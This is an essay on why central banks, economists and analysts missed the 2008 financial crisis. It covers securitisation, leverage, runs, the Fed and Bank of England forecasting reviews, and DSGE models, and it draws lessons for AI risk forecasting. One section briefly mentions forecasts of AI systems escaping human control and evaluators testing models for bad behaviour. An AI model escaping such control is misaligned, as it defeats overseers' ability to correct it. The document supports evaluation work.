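# What the missed financial crisis of 2008 teaches about blind spots in AI risk forecasting

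## What happened in 2008, and what it means to miss a crisis

The financial crisis of 2007–08 began with losses on American home loans and led to the deepest recession in the United States since the Second World War. *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, a history by Weinberg for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reports that output fell 4.3 percent from peak to trough and unemployment rose from below 5 percent to 10 percent. Experts at central banks, universities, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the agencies that grade bonds were responsible for understanding risks of this kind, but most of them did not foresee the crisis. Officials and academics spent the following years investigating why.

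Governments and companies act on forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and what damage they might cause. If the failures of 2008 came from the way institutions worked, rather than from bad luck or a few poor judgements, AI forecasters could be making the same kind of errors. Checking this requires an account of the crisis and a careful look at what it means to have missed it.

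### From home loans to a run on the banks

US house prices rose at double-digit annual rates for 27 months in a row, up to early 2006, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. Interest rates were very low, and lenders offered mortgages to subprime borrowers, whose weak credit records would earlier have ruled them out. Rising prices made these loans look safe. Duca's *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* explains that borrowers who could not pay could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against it, so investors at first saw few losses. Many measures of loan quality were also based on prime mortgages, which go to people with good credit, and took little account of the new products.

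Subprime lenders sold most of their loans for securitisation, in which loans are pooled and investors buy claims on the pool's payments. Banks divided each pool into tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. For example, a $100 million pool might have a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle one of $15 million and a senior one of $80 million. If defaults cost the pool $4 million, only holders of the bottom tranche lose money. If defaults cost $12 million, the bottom tranche is wiped out and the middle one loses $7 million. The senior tranche loses nothing until losses pass $20 million, which is how a pool of risky loans could produce a large security with the top credit rating, AAA.

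The lower-rated tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled them as well and cut the new pool into tranches, creating collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. According to the FDIC, about 80 percent of CDO tranches carried high ratings, even though they were made from lower-rated ones. Those ratings made sense only if the underlying pools did not go bad at the same time.

Many of the buyers were banks and investment firms that used leverage, meaning that they bought assets with borrowed money. A firm with $100 of assets and $10 of its own money has a leverage ratio of 10, and a 10 percent fall in prices wipes out its stake. The higher the ratio, the smaller the fall needed to do this. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that by one measure the five major American investment banks had ratios as high as 40 to 1 by 2007. In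 a passage quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, the commission wrote that a drop of less than 3 percent could wipe out a firm at that level.

Smaller losses do damage too. If the $100 of assets falls to $95, the firm has $5 of its own left against $90 of debt. To bring its ratio back to 10, it has to sell $45 of assets, nearly half of what it holds. When many firms sell the same securities at once, prices drop again, which forces more selling.

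Much of the borrowed money was also very short-term. Firms raised it through repos, which are loans against securities, usually overnight, and through commercial paper, which is a short-term promissory note. Lenders could leave by declining to renew. Unlike depositors in an ordinary bank, who have government insurance and so little reason to run, these lenders relied on collateral and credit ratings, and they ran when they came to doubt them. Bernanke (2012), who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, described the result as a classic financial panic in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*.

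House prices peaked in July 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent, on the index that the FDIC follows. (Weinberg uses another index, on which prices peaked in early 2007 and fell by over a fifth.) Defaults rose, and investors began to doubt any investment based on mortgages. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended three funds because it could no longer put a fair value on their holdings after a "complete evaporation of liquidity" in parts of the American market. On 9 August the European Central Bank lent €94.8 billion to 49 institutions, as MercoPress reported in *Central banks inject funds to contain fears of global credit crunch* (2007).

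The financial system was under strain for more than a year before the worst of the crisis. The investment bank Bear Stearns suffered a run in March 2008, and the Federal Reserve lent $30 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take it over. On 7 September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that bought and repackaged mortgages. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, ran short of cash and needed an $85 billion loan. That week investors pulled $169 billion from money market funds, which they had regarded as nearly as safe as bank deposits. Creditors could not tell which firms held the losses, and it was easier to withdraw from all of them than to check. This was an example of systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails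 together, which can be large even when each part looks safe.

### Vulnerability, trigger, timing and severity

A forecaster in 2006 could have missed four things: the financial system's vulnerability, the trigger of the crisis, its timing, and its severity, meaning how far the damage would spread. The system was already vulnerable because it had thin capital, relied on overnight funding, and held mortgage risk in places where nobody could add it up. Losses on subprime loans then triggered the crisis.

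Bernanke separated triggers from vulnerabilities because the trigger looked too small for its effects. By the data of the time, subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 totalled well under $1 trillion. Global stock markets sometimes lose more on paper in a day than investors lost on subprime loans in the whole crisis, with little consequence. Even the entire housing bust looked too small to explain the crisis. By 2012 it had erased nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth, but the collapse of internet company shares in the dot-com bust a few years earlier had erased more than $8 trillion and brought only a short, mild recession. Bernanke's explanation is that the dot-com losses were spread across many kinds of investor, while the mortgage losses fell on a small number of highly leveraged firms at the centre of the system.

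Bernanke (2013), in *Monitoring the Financial System*, conceded that neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted the crisis. He argued that because shocks are inevitable, the essential job is to find and reduce vulnerabilities. That distinction may appeal to a central banker because it excuses him for not foreseeing the trigger, but missing the vulnerabilities is harder to excuse, since they build up over years and there is time to look for them. A regulator can also act without guessing the trigger, because a bank with more capital is safer against a housing bust and most other shocks. But nobody can use mortgage data to predict the week a run will start, because runs start when lenders fear that other lenders are about to leave.

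A fair review judges forecasters most strictly for missing a vulnerability and most leniently for missing the date of the crisis. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) judges the IMF by that standard. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was much harsher on the Federal Reserve than Bernanke was, but it also distinguished vulnerabilities "years in the making" from the spark that set off the crisis.

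Severity falls somewhere between, because it depends partly on the vulnerability. Bernanke (2014) recalled that he and other policymakers knew house prices might decline but used the dot-com bust to predict what would happen next. Only someone who had seen where the leverage was could have known that the dot-com bust was a bad guide.

A pessimist can repeat an undated warning every year until it comes true, so there is a case for being stricter about timing. Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, a letter to the Queen for the British Academy, wrote that predicting the nature of the problem is not enough without predicting its timing. But a better remedy than requiring a date is to require forecasters to explain how the damage would happen and roughly how large it would be.

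Some analysts understood what could cause a crisis and still failed to predict one. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, reviewed analysts' reports from the period and found that most understood that falling house prices would be disastrous for the mortgage market but thought such a fall unlikely. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) examined the same problem in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*. A passage of theirs that appears in Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* describes a Lehman Brothers analysis of losses under several paths of house prices. Lehman's analysts gave a probability of 5 percent to the "meltdown" path, the only one that threatened any AAA tranche.

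These analysts got the conditional forecast (the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens first) right. If they made a mistake, it was in giving that first event a probability of 5 percent. A single crash cannot prove that this was too low. But even if 5 percent was right, it was a considerable tail risk (the risk of an unlikely outcome with very large consequences) for securities that investors bought as close to riskless.

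### When an error is structural

A structural blind spot is an error that recurs because of the way an institution organises, pays or equips its people, and not because one person misjudged. Three tests help to tell it from an ordinary mistake:

1. Forecasters shared the error, including forecasters who worked separately.
2. The error persisted when contrary data were available.
3. A reviewer can trace it to incentives, tools or organisation.

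A shared failure to foresee a crisis proves little by itself, since an event without any warning signs surprises everyone. But the 2008 crisis had warning signs. The Inquiry Commission listed an explosion in risky lending, an unsustainable rise in house prices, widespread reports of predatory loans and rapid growth in overnight borrowing. A market index of subprime risk, the ABX, had also existed since the start of 2006, and the FDIC history notes that the versions launched in 2007 dropped sharply as soon as they appeared.

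Faulty tools were one reason the crisis was missed. Examples include the gauges built on prime loans and the national statistics, which Bernanke pointed out in 2013 had recorded the boom in mortgage borrowing accurately but could not show how far lending standards had fallen. The way oversight was organised also contributed. Before the crisis, no US agency had both the mandate and the power to limit risks to the financial system as a whole, and many firms outside ordinary banking did not have to report their positions to anyone. The argument about incentives is harder to make.

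Foote and colleagues think that lenders, investors and borrowers all believed house prices would keep rising. In their view, the evidence refutes the popular account that insiders knew the loans were bad and passed them on for a fee. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, so hidden jumps in payments cannot explain most of the foreclosures. Mortgage firms also kept much of the risk themselves, and their losses nearly brought down the system, which would be odd if they had known the loans were bad. Economists have no robust theory of how people come to believe that prices will keep rising.

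That is strong evidence against the claim that insiders cheated outsiders. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on tools and organisation, because a shared belief that prices would rise does not explain why no agency was responsible for asking what would happen if they fell. Still, it sets a limit on structural explanations that applies well beyond mortgages. If everyone is too optimistic and nobody can identify an institutional cause, the error is shared, but there is no good reason to call it structural.

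Hindsight makes the crisis look easier to predict than it was. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* reported three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's view of the past. Subjects who learned what had happened came to see it as having been relatively inevitable, a tendency Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". In June 2006, a month before house prices peaked, Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies made a careful and reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong. It expected a soft landing because large falls in house prices seldom happen without heavy overbuilding or major job losses, and it could find neither. House prices also had not fallen sharply nationwide since the Great Depression.

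The Inquiry Commission's verdict that the crisis was "avoidable" calls for the same caution. The six Democratic members endorsed the commission's conclusions and the four Republicans dissented, as KUNC reported in *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011). A reviewer can guard against hindsight by using only what a forecaster could have known at the time, and by counting false alarms as well as correct warnings.

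### Who forecasts and evaluates AI

The AI models at issue come mostly from a few frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers track progress largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. After that, researchers can learn little from it about further progress.

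Capability forecasts are estimates of what models will be able to do by some date. Some come from surveys and panels of AI experts. Others come from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute recruit them for forecasting tournaments. Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR measure how models have improved and publish the trends, which they and others extend into the future.

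Forecasts of harm cover risks such as AI-assisted attacks, accidents, and systems that escape human control. Expert panels and superforecasters produce many of these too, and the laboratories and some government bodies publish their own risk assessments. Evaluators have the narrower job of testing a particular model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, often shortly before its release. Laboratory staff do much of this testing, alongside government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

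Capability forecasts usually include a number and a date, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Most forecasts of catastrophic harm have no outcome to compare them with. Their reviewers are like a bank supervisor in 2006, who could examine the vulnerabilities but didn't have the hindsight that came with the crash.

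## Why the central banks' forecasts missed the recession

In October 2007, two months after BNP Paribas suspended its funds, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.6 percent in 2008. It shrank by 3.3 percent. In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Potter (2011) reviewed the New York Fed's forecasts to find out why they were so wrong.

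Potter compared these errors with ordinary ones. Based on forecasts from 1986 to 2006, an October forecast of the next year's growth should fall within 1.3 percentage points of the outcome 70 percent of the time. This one was off by 5.9 points. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was off by 4.4 points, or more than six million people, compared with a usual margin of 0.7 points. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, an unemployment miss that large would be six standard deviations and should happen about twice in a billion forecasts.

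Potter calls the normal distribution an erroneous assumption here, but the choice of years was also a problem. The years fall in the Great Moderation, the two decades before the crisis when American output and inflation fluctuated unusually little, so a margin of error based on them reflects only how far off forecasts were in calm conditions.

Part of the error in the growth forecast came from later revisions to the data. Potter told readers who commented on the article that statisticians had first estimated growth in 2008 as only mildly negative and later revised it down. But statisticians hardly revise the unemployment rate, which makes it a fairer test, and the forecast for unemployment was just as bad.

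Throughout the period, the New York Fed's staff thought growth was more likely to fall short of their forecast than to exceed it, and they were somewhat gloomier about a severe downturn than private forecasters. But they did not put the probability of a recession as deep as the real one above 15 percent until the autumn of 2008, after Lehman had failed. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, then used public data to compare the United States with more countries and worse periods. He pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went through depressions. Taking that into account raised the probability to about 50 percent.

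The mortgage analysts at Lehman knew what a fall in house prices would do but thought it unlikely. The economists misjudged both how likely a recession was and how deep it would be if it came. Potter said that very few of them, even if they assumed a recession, expected one this deep.

Potter names three failures of analysis. Staff who studied house prices in 2004 and 2005 found no convincing evidence that they were too high, so they played down the risk of a large fall. Nobody closely studied the new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because economists assumed that markets were efficient. Although staff understood from mid-2007 that a financial crisis was possible, they did not work out until 2008 how a crisis and a shrinking economy would make each other worse. Potter thinks complacency after years of economic stability mattered more than any of these failures. Ng and Tambalotti (2012),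 in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, tried to measure how far that stability had made such a recession look nearly impossible.

Potter comments that a more robust approach to house prices would have required much less than convincing evidence. The staff had asked, as researchers would, whether the data showed that houses were overpriced. A central bank also needs to know whether a fall in prices is likely enough to prepare for, and a fall can be that likely even when the evidence of overpricing is weak.

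### What the Federal Reserve's committee discussed

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, did no better than the staff in New York. According to a study by Lansing and Pyle, described in FA Magazine, the members' own forecasts missed the recession, underestimated it once it began, and then were repeatedly too optimistic about the speed of the recovery.

The FOMC releases transcripts of its meetings after five years, so researchers can read what officials said before anyone knew the outcome. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used sociological work on culture and framing to explain why the committee was so slow to recognise the coming collapse. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) summarises their working paper on the transcripts, which found surprisingly little awareness of a serious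 financial crisis as late as December 2007. Members could not see how the housing market, subprime lending and mortgage securities were connected. The three sociologists blame macroeconomic theory, which the committee used to make sense of the economy.

Golub, Kaya and Reay, in VoxEU, counted words in the same transcripts and found little discussion in 2004–06 of the systemic risks from CDOs or from credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Mentions jumped in 2007, after the trouble had started. Such counts rely on hindsight, because a researcher in 2014 knows which words to search for.

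The count of references to Long-Term Capital Management is harder to dismiss. This highly leveraged hedge fund, which held complex derivatives, nearly collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve brokered its rescue. Laurence Meyer, then a Fed governor, told the committee that the episode was important to study. Between 1999 and 2006, the fund came up only twice at the committee's meetings, both times in passing.

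Officials discussed house prices at length. At a meeting in June 2005, some staff argued that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20 percent, while others said that rising home equity had made mortgages safer. Potter notes that Alan Greenspan, the chairman, challenged an assumption behind the New York Fed's own work on house prices. Susan Bies, a governor, warned that lenders were starting to repeat risky practices, and Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed wondered about untested credit instruments. By the end of the second day, Bies was no longer very concerned, because banks had record profits and capital, which she thought gave them "a huge cushion."

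The committee discussed the banks, but only their reported capital. To go further, it needed to ask which firms held the mortgage risk, how much they had borrowed against it, and how quickly their lenders could withdraw funding. The Federal Reserve had about 2,500 supervisory staff who could have helped answer these questions, but they rarely attended the committee's meetings. Golub and colleagues found only eight mentions of their division in the transcripts from 1996 to 2007. In March 2008, the month of the run on Bear Stearns, Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed said it was great to see some of them at the table and suggested having them come to meetings.

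The meetings left little room for such questions. Meyer recalled that each member spoke for about five minutes and then gave way to the next. Discussion centred on the staff's forecast, the Greenbook, which Meyer jokingly called the committee's thirteenth member. Over 60 percent of references to it in 2005–07 were supportive. The model behind the forecast had only a limited financial sector. In September 2007 the research director, David Stockton, told the committee that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

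Greenspan and Bernanke also believed that bubbles were hard to identify and that a central bank could limit the damage after a bubble burst, as the Federal Reserve had in 2001. They therefore had less reason to find out in advance who would be hurt.

Golub and colleagues doubt that abstract academic models explain much of the error, because the committee's discussions were pragmatic and its members disagreed. They put more weight on routines and the separation between divisions. Their dispute with the sociologists cannot be settled from the transcripts, because there is no comparable committee with different routines or a different theory. But Bies had the banks in mind and was still reassured, which suggests that inviting more supervisors would not have been enough. The error fits the description of a structural blind spot because it was widely shared, persisted despite contrary evidence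 and, on either explanation, came from the committee's tools and organisation.

### How often forecasters miss recessions

Features of the Federal Reserve may not explain all of this, so it helps to know how forecasters usually do. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which output fell and counts 153 of them, 12 percent of all the years in the data. The table shows the record of the consensus, the average of private forecasts.

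| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions they predicted, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The IMF's forecasts were almost identical. Naked Capitalism (2014) quotes an earlier analysis by Ahir and Loungani, which found that near the end of the previous year, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09. In September 2009, once they understood how bad the crisis was, they predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010 and were right about three.

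Early forecasts caught only 5 of the 153 recessions partly because each forecast was a single number. When only 12 percent of years are recessions, growth is nearly always more likely, and a sensible forecaster will predict it until there is strong evidence against it. The few early predictions of recession were still informative, since 5 of the 13 came true, about three times the base rate. The 69 recessions that forecasters were still missing in April of the recession year are harder to excuse. By then they usually knew that something was wrong, but they revised their forecasts in small steps and remained too optimistic by 2 percentage points on average.

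One possible reason is that forecasters lose more by raising a false alarm than they gain by being right. But An and colleagues found that forecasters underestimated economic booms in much the same way, even though they have no bad news to hide in a boom. They therefore favoured explanations based on a lack of information, including models that cannot produce large swings in the economy, over those based on a lack of incentives. They also suggested that forecasters may be reluctant to absorb news, good or bad. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to their results.

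By this record, failing to predict a recession for 2008 was ordinary. The low probability that forecasters gave to a deep recession is the failure that deserves a post-mortem. The probabilities given to severe outcomes matter in AI forecasts too, because a panel's median date for a capability, or its median estimate of a harm, can stay the same while a minority of the panel becomes much more worried.

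Potter later looked to other fields for help, and in the speech *Models only get you so far* he compared the missed recession with the intelligence agencies' error over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. After that error, a US intelligence research agency sponsored the forecasting tournament that produced the research on superforecasters, whose successors now forecast AI.

### Two reports from the Bank of England

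The Bank of England published many warnings about finance in its twice-yearly Financial Stability Reports, as Besley and Hennessy pointed out to the Queen. Yet its quarterly forecasts of growth and inflation kept showing a steady expansion until the crisis was under way.

These reports addressed different questions. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, explains that the Bank's central forecasts are modal, meaning that they give the most likely outcome. Suppose the Bank's staff see a 90 percent chance that the economy will grow by 2.5 percent and a 10 percent chance of a crisis in which it shrinks by 4 percent. The modal forecast is growth of 2.5 percent. If the chance of a crisis doubles to 20 percent, the forecast stays the same, although somebody writing about financial stability would find the change alarming.

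In this example, the average forecast falls only from 1.85 to 1.2 percent, which looks like slower growth rather than a banking crisis.

The Bank also bases its forecasts on market prices, including the path of interest rates that investors expect. This is reasonable in normal times, because it saves policymakers from guessing every price themselves. But the stability reports warned that investors were underestimating risk. If they were, their optimism was built into the forecasts of growth and inflation.

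The Bank of England's fan charts surrounded the central forecast with shaded bands for less likely outcomes, and the committee could skew the bands towards worse ones. But to use them for a banking crisis, somebody had to turn a warning about banks into an estimate of lost output, and the models were little help with that. The Bank had published its concerns about finance, yet its growth forecasts stayed much the same. This is more evidence that the Federal Reserve needed more than a few supervisors at its meetings.

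### From Stockton to Bernanke

In 2012 the Bank of England's governing body, the Court, commissioned a review of the Bank's forecasting from David Stockton, who had told the FOMC in 2007 that the turmoil did not feed into its models. The Bank's *Forecast errors* quotes his finding that its recent forecasts were noticeably worse than before the crisis and marginally worse than those of outsiders. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets British interest rates, had persistently predicted too much growth and too little inflation. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters are not learning from them, because those who did would soon start missing in both directions.

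Stockton offered 21 options for improvement, according to Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*. These included encouraging staff to be more assertive and challenge the "house view", and bringing financial stability risks into the Bank's forecasts. The latter was the closest anyone came to an official admission that the Bank had kept those risks separate from its forecasts. Stockton also criticised the MPC for not analysing its errors systematically. The Bank's response included a fuller evaluation of its forecasts. *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010* divided each fan chart into five equally likely parts and counted how often the outcome fell in each. If the fan charts were accurate, about a fifth of the outcomes should fall in each part.

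British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates what its models would have predicted if staff had known the later path of energy prices. Those prices, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, account for about half of the error, and other global factors account for most of the rest. Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, thinks it odd to call such errors a failure, and in *Central reservations* (2026) he compares doing so to marking this week's homework with last week's answer key.

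That is a fair defence of the forecasts for the peak, but not of the later ones. After 2022 the Bank repeatedly predicted too little inflation and wage growth, even though everyone knew about the energy shock by then. Its staff now think that high prices fed into wages more strongly than they expected and that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and pay. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* attributes the original misjudgement to too much confidence that people would keep expecting low inflation.

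In 2023 the Bank invited Bernanke to review its forecasting. He conducted about 60 interviews with colleagues, spent three weeks at the Bank and compared its record with those of six other central banks, which had done about as badly. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable and that any faults in method were common to central banks in general. The comparison supports him, though a former central banker may be inclined to reach this conclusion.

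Bernanke found that the Bank's software was old and that its main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff were so busy producing each forecast that they had too little time to maintain the models or learn from past errors. They tended to start from the previous forecast and adjust it slightly, and they used judgement to mask problems in the models. Twelve years earlier, Stockton had also complained that the Bank did not learn systematically from its errors. Bernanke found the same problem even though the Bank had tried to correct it in between, so it is unlikely to be one person's fault.

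Bernanke made twelve recommendations. The Bank should first repair its software and data, and over time replace or thoroughly rework COMPASS. The new set of models should cover the financial sector in detail and should not assume that people always expect inflation to return to target. Staff should explain their large errors and meet the MPC regularly to discuss them. The Bank should publish alternative scenarios showing what would happen if, say, energy prices rose sharply, and give less prominence to the central forecast. Bernanke also advised the Bank to drop the fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and attracted little public attention.

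### What had changed by 2026

The Bank adopted much of this advice. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the MPC considers several models and scenarios. The central forecast is now a baseline that most members find reasonable, rather than the committee's "best collective judgement". Since November 2025 the minutes have included space for each member to explain their view. The Bank kept the fan charts "for now", but based them on past forecast errors and stopped tilting them to express the committee's judgement about risks. It also improved how COMPASS handles energy, without replacing the model. In January 2026 it published its first Forecast Evaluation Report, along with the code. The Bank of England (2026) reports good progress and plans more changes.

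The evaluation report gives little sign that the Bank's forecasts have improved. The typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. Most of that increase reflects a more turbulent economy, since rival models and outside forecasters also did worse, and none of them would have beaten the Bank overall. So the Bank has roughly kept pace with others, which is slightly better than Stockton found in 2012. Most of these forecasts were made before Bernanke's reforms, so we cannot use them to judge whether the reforms work.

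Newer evidence is mixed. Taylor points out that from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank's forecasts again erred in one direction, this time by overestimating inflation and underestimating unemployment. He blames the reliance on market interest rates and the habit of building each forecast on the last one, which Bernanke had criticised in 2024.

War in the Middle East then drove up energy prices. By April 2026 Bank of England staff expected inflation of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, 1.4 points more than they had in February (*Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026*). The Bank's report that month contained three scenarios and no central forecast. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of the year (Reuters, 2026). In the worst, it reached 6.2 percent in early 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran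 war*). The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* for July 2026 included a central forecast again, along with a milder and an adverse scenario. By the November report inflation had reached 3.5 percent, and the Bank expected about 5 percent by the middle of 2027.

That outlook lies between April's mildest and worst scenarios, so it would not surprise anyone who had prepared for all three. In 2007, by contrast, the central forecast did not show what a banking crisis would do. The scenarios improve communication and perhaps policy, because the MPC can plan for a bad outcome without having to predict it. It is still unknown whether the Bank has become better at judging how likely the bad outcome is.

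As Taylor observes, scenarios cannot supply a probability distribution. Without probabilities, nobody can check whether the Bank gave the bad scenario enough weight. The fan charts made that check possible, which is a good reason to improve them instead of dropping them.

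## Why academic economics had no place for a banking crisis

On 5 November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics. When economists there told her about the turmoil in the markets, she asked why nobody had noticed it coming. Luis Garicano, a professor at the school, answered that "at every stage, someone was relying on somebody else" (Bezemer, *No One Saw This Coming*, 2009).

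The following June, the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, held a forum of 33 academics, officials, bankers and journalists to work out a fuller answer. Besley and Hennessy summarised the discussion in their 22 July 2009 letter to the Queen.

They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its exact form, timing or severity. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had repeatedly warned that markets were underestimating risk. Others had worried about the huge savings of China and other countries. Those savings pushed down returns on safe investments, so investors took more risk, and cheap credit drove up house prices.

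The warnings had little effect because most people trusted the banks, some of which claimed to have spread their risks so widely that hardly any were left. Almost everyone also benefited from the boom. Households had cheap credit, bankers had large bonuses and the government had high tax revenues. Inflation was low, so central banks saw no sign that the economy was overheating, and they expected to be able to repair the damage after a bubble burst.

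Besley and Hennessy mainly argued that responsibility was divided. Each institution did its own job, often well by the usual measures. One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but risk managers mostly studied particular loans and securities. No authority was responsible for how the risks added up. In their letter, Besley and Hennessy blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

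The argument supports a stronger conclusion than that, because if no authority had jurisdiction over the whole system, a supervisor with more imagination would still have had no power to act. Besley and Hennessy also said little about economists, except that their models were good at predicting small, short-term risks. Samuel Brittan, a Financial Times columnist whom the Academy listed as a participant, dissociated himself from the letter in *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs* (2009). The Academy later sent the Queen a second letter, *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning* (2010), on how officials might spot the next crisis.

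Other economists also wrote to the Queen. A week after the Academy's letter, Thomas Palley published *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), which blamed the sociology of the profession. He wrote that economists had to accept the dominant view or face exclusion, and that the crisis was predictable and had been predicted. In August, Geoffrey Hodgson and nine colleagues blamed the way economists are trained. In their *Letter to the Queen* (2009), they complained that mathematical technique had pushed history, psychology and the study of institutions out of leading graduate courses. They quoted a 1991 American Economic Association commission, which worried that these courses were producing "idiot savants skilled in technique".

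These critics disliked mainstream economics, so they were likely to blame it. But the complaint from 1991 cannot be hindsight, and it can be checked. If Hodgson and his colleagues were right, a banking crisis should be hard to describe with the models that economists learned and used.

### A model economy without banks

The leading models were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because they follow an economy over time, stochastic because random shocks hit it, and general equilibrium because they solve for all its markets together. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) describes the version at the core of the main pre-crisis models.

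In the models, a single "representative" household stood for everyone. In each period it received wages, rent from the capital it hired out to firms, and income from financial assets, and it decided how much to consume and invest. It never hit a borrowing limit. Prices and wages adjusted slowly, so when the central bank cut interest rates, output rose for a while. The models usually assumed rational expectations, meaning that people forecast the future as if they knew how the model worked.

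Economists built these models to study the effects of policy, and they tested them on how the economy responds to an unexpected change in interest rates. In the data, consumption and investment rise gradually after a cut and then fade. Simple models made them jump at once, so economists added consumer habits and a cost of changing investment quickly. A model can pass this test without including banks. *Why Central Bank Models Failed and How to Repair Them* (Naked Capitalism, 2016) points out that popular versions before the crisis left out banking and finance, treating them as a by-product of the real economy.

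Suppose a bank holds $100 of long-term loans and owes $1 to each of 90 lenders, who can ask for their money back at any time. If the bank had to sell all its loans in a hurry, it would get only $80. It can repay everyone if the lenders wait, but if they all ask for their money at once, the last ten get nothing. A lender who expects the others to wait should wait too, and one who expects them to ask should try to ask first. The bank can therefore survive or collapse with the same loans, depending on what its lenders expect of each other.

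A bank run cannot happen in the standard pre-2008 model. The model has no bank that owes money on demand and holds assets that are hard to sell, and its single household has no other lenders who might withdraw first. Economists also usually solved these models with an approximation that works near the economy's long-run path. In that approximation, a shock twice as large has twice the effect, so a modest loss on mortgages cannot cause a collapse.

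Economists knew how to model a run. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig had done it in 1983, using much the same logic as the example above. But Christiano writes in *Rollover Crisis in DSGE Models* that most people believed deposit insurance had ended runs, and that this belief was "baked into DSGE models". He adds that very few academics, regulators or bankers recognised how large the shadow banking system had become by 2005. Shadow banks are firms outside ordinary banking that also fund long-term assets with short-term debt. Economists left runs out of their models for these reasons, and the models then could not show them that the belief was wrong.

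*The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009), often called the Dahlem report, was much harsher. It came out of a week of discussions at a 2008 workshop. Colander, Föllmer and colleagues argued that a model with one representative agent treats the whole economy as one person, which leaves no room for systemic risk. To reproduce the crisis in such a model, an economist would have to add an enormous shock from outside the economy, such as an asteroid strike.

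The risk models that banks and investors used had a similar flaw. Each user assumed that everyone else would carry on as before, an assumption that fails when many users follow the same model. In October 1987, many investors were using automated strategies that called for selling as prices fell, and American share prices dropped by about 20 percent in a day.

Colander and colleagues also accused financial economists of an ethical failure. They thought the people who built the models were too clever not to know the models' limits, and must have decided that warning the public was not their job. This is the weakest part of their report, because it relies on a guess about what the model builders knew. Mortgage firms lost money on their own products, which suggests that clever people can believe in a bad model.

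The criticism of the models themselves is stronger, because anyone can check what they contain. It still doesn't prove that the models caused the Federal Reserve committee's mistakes, since Golub and colleagues found that the committee's discussions were pragmatic. But if a member had worried about a run, they could not have used the standard models to estimate how much it would reduce output.

### Why calm looked permanent

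Recent history also seemed to show that the economy had become safer. In a speech on the Great Moderation, Bernanke (2004) cited research showing that the variability of quarterly growth had halved since the mid-1980s and the variability of inflation had fallen by about two thirds. Both also became less variable in many other advanced economies, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation*.

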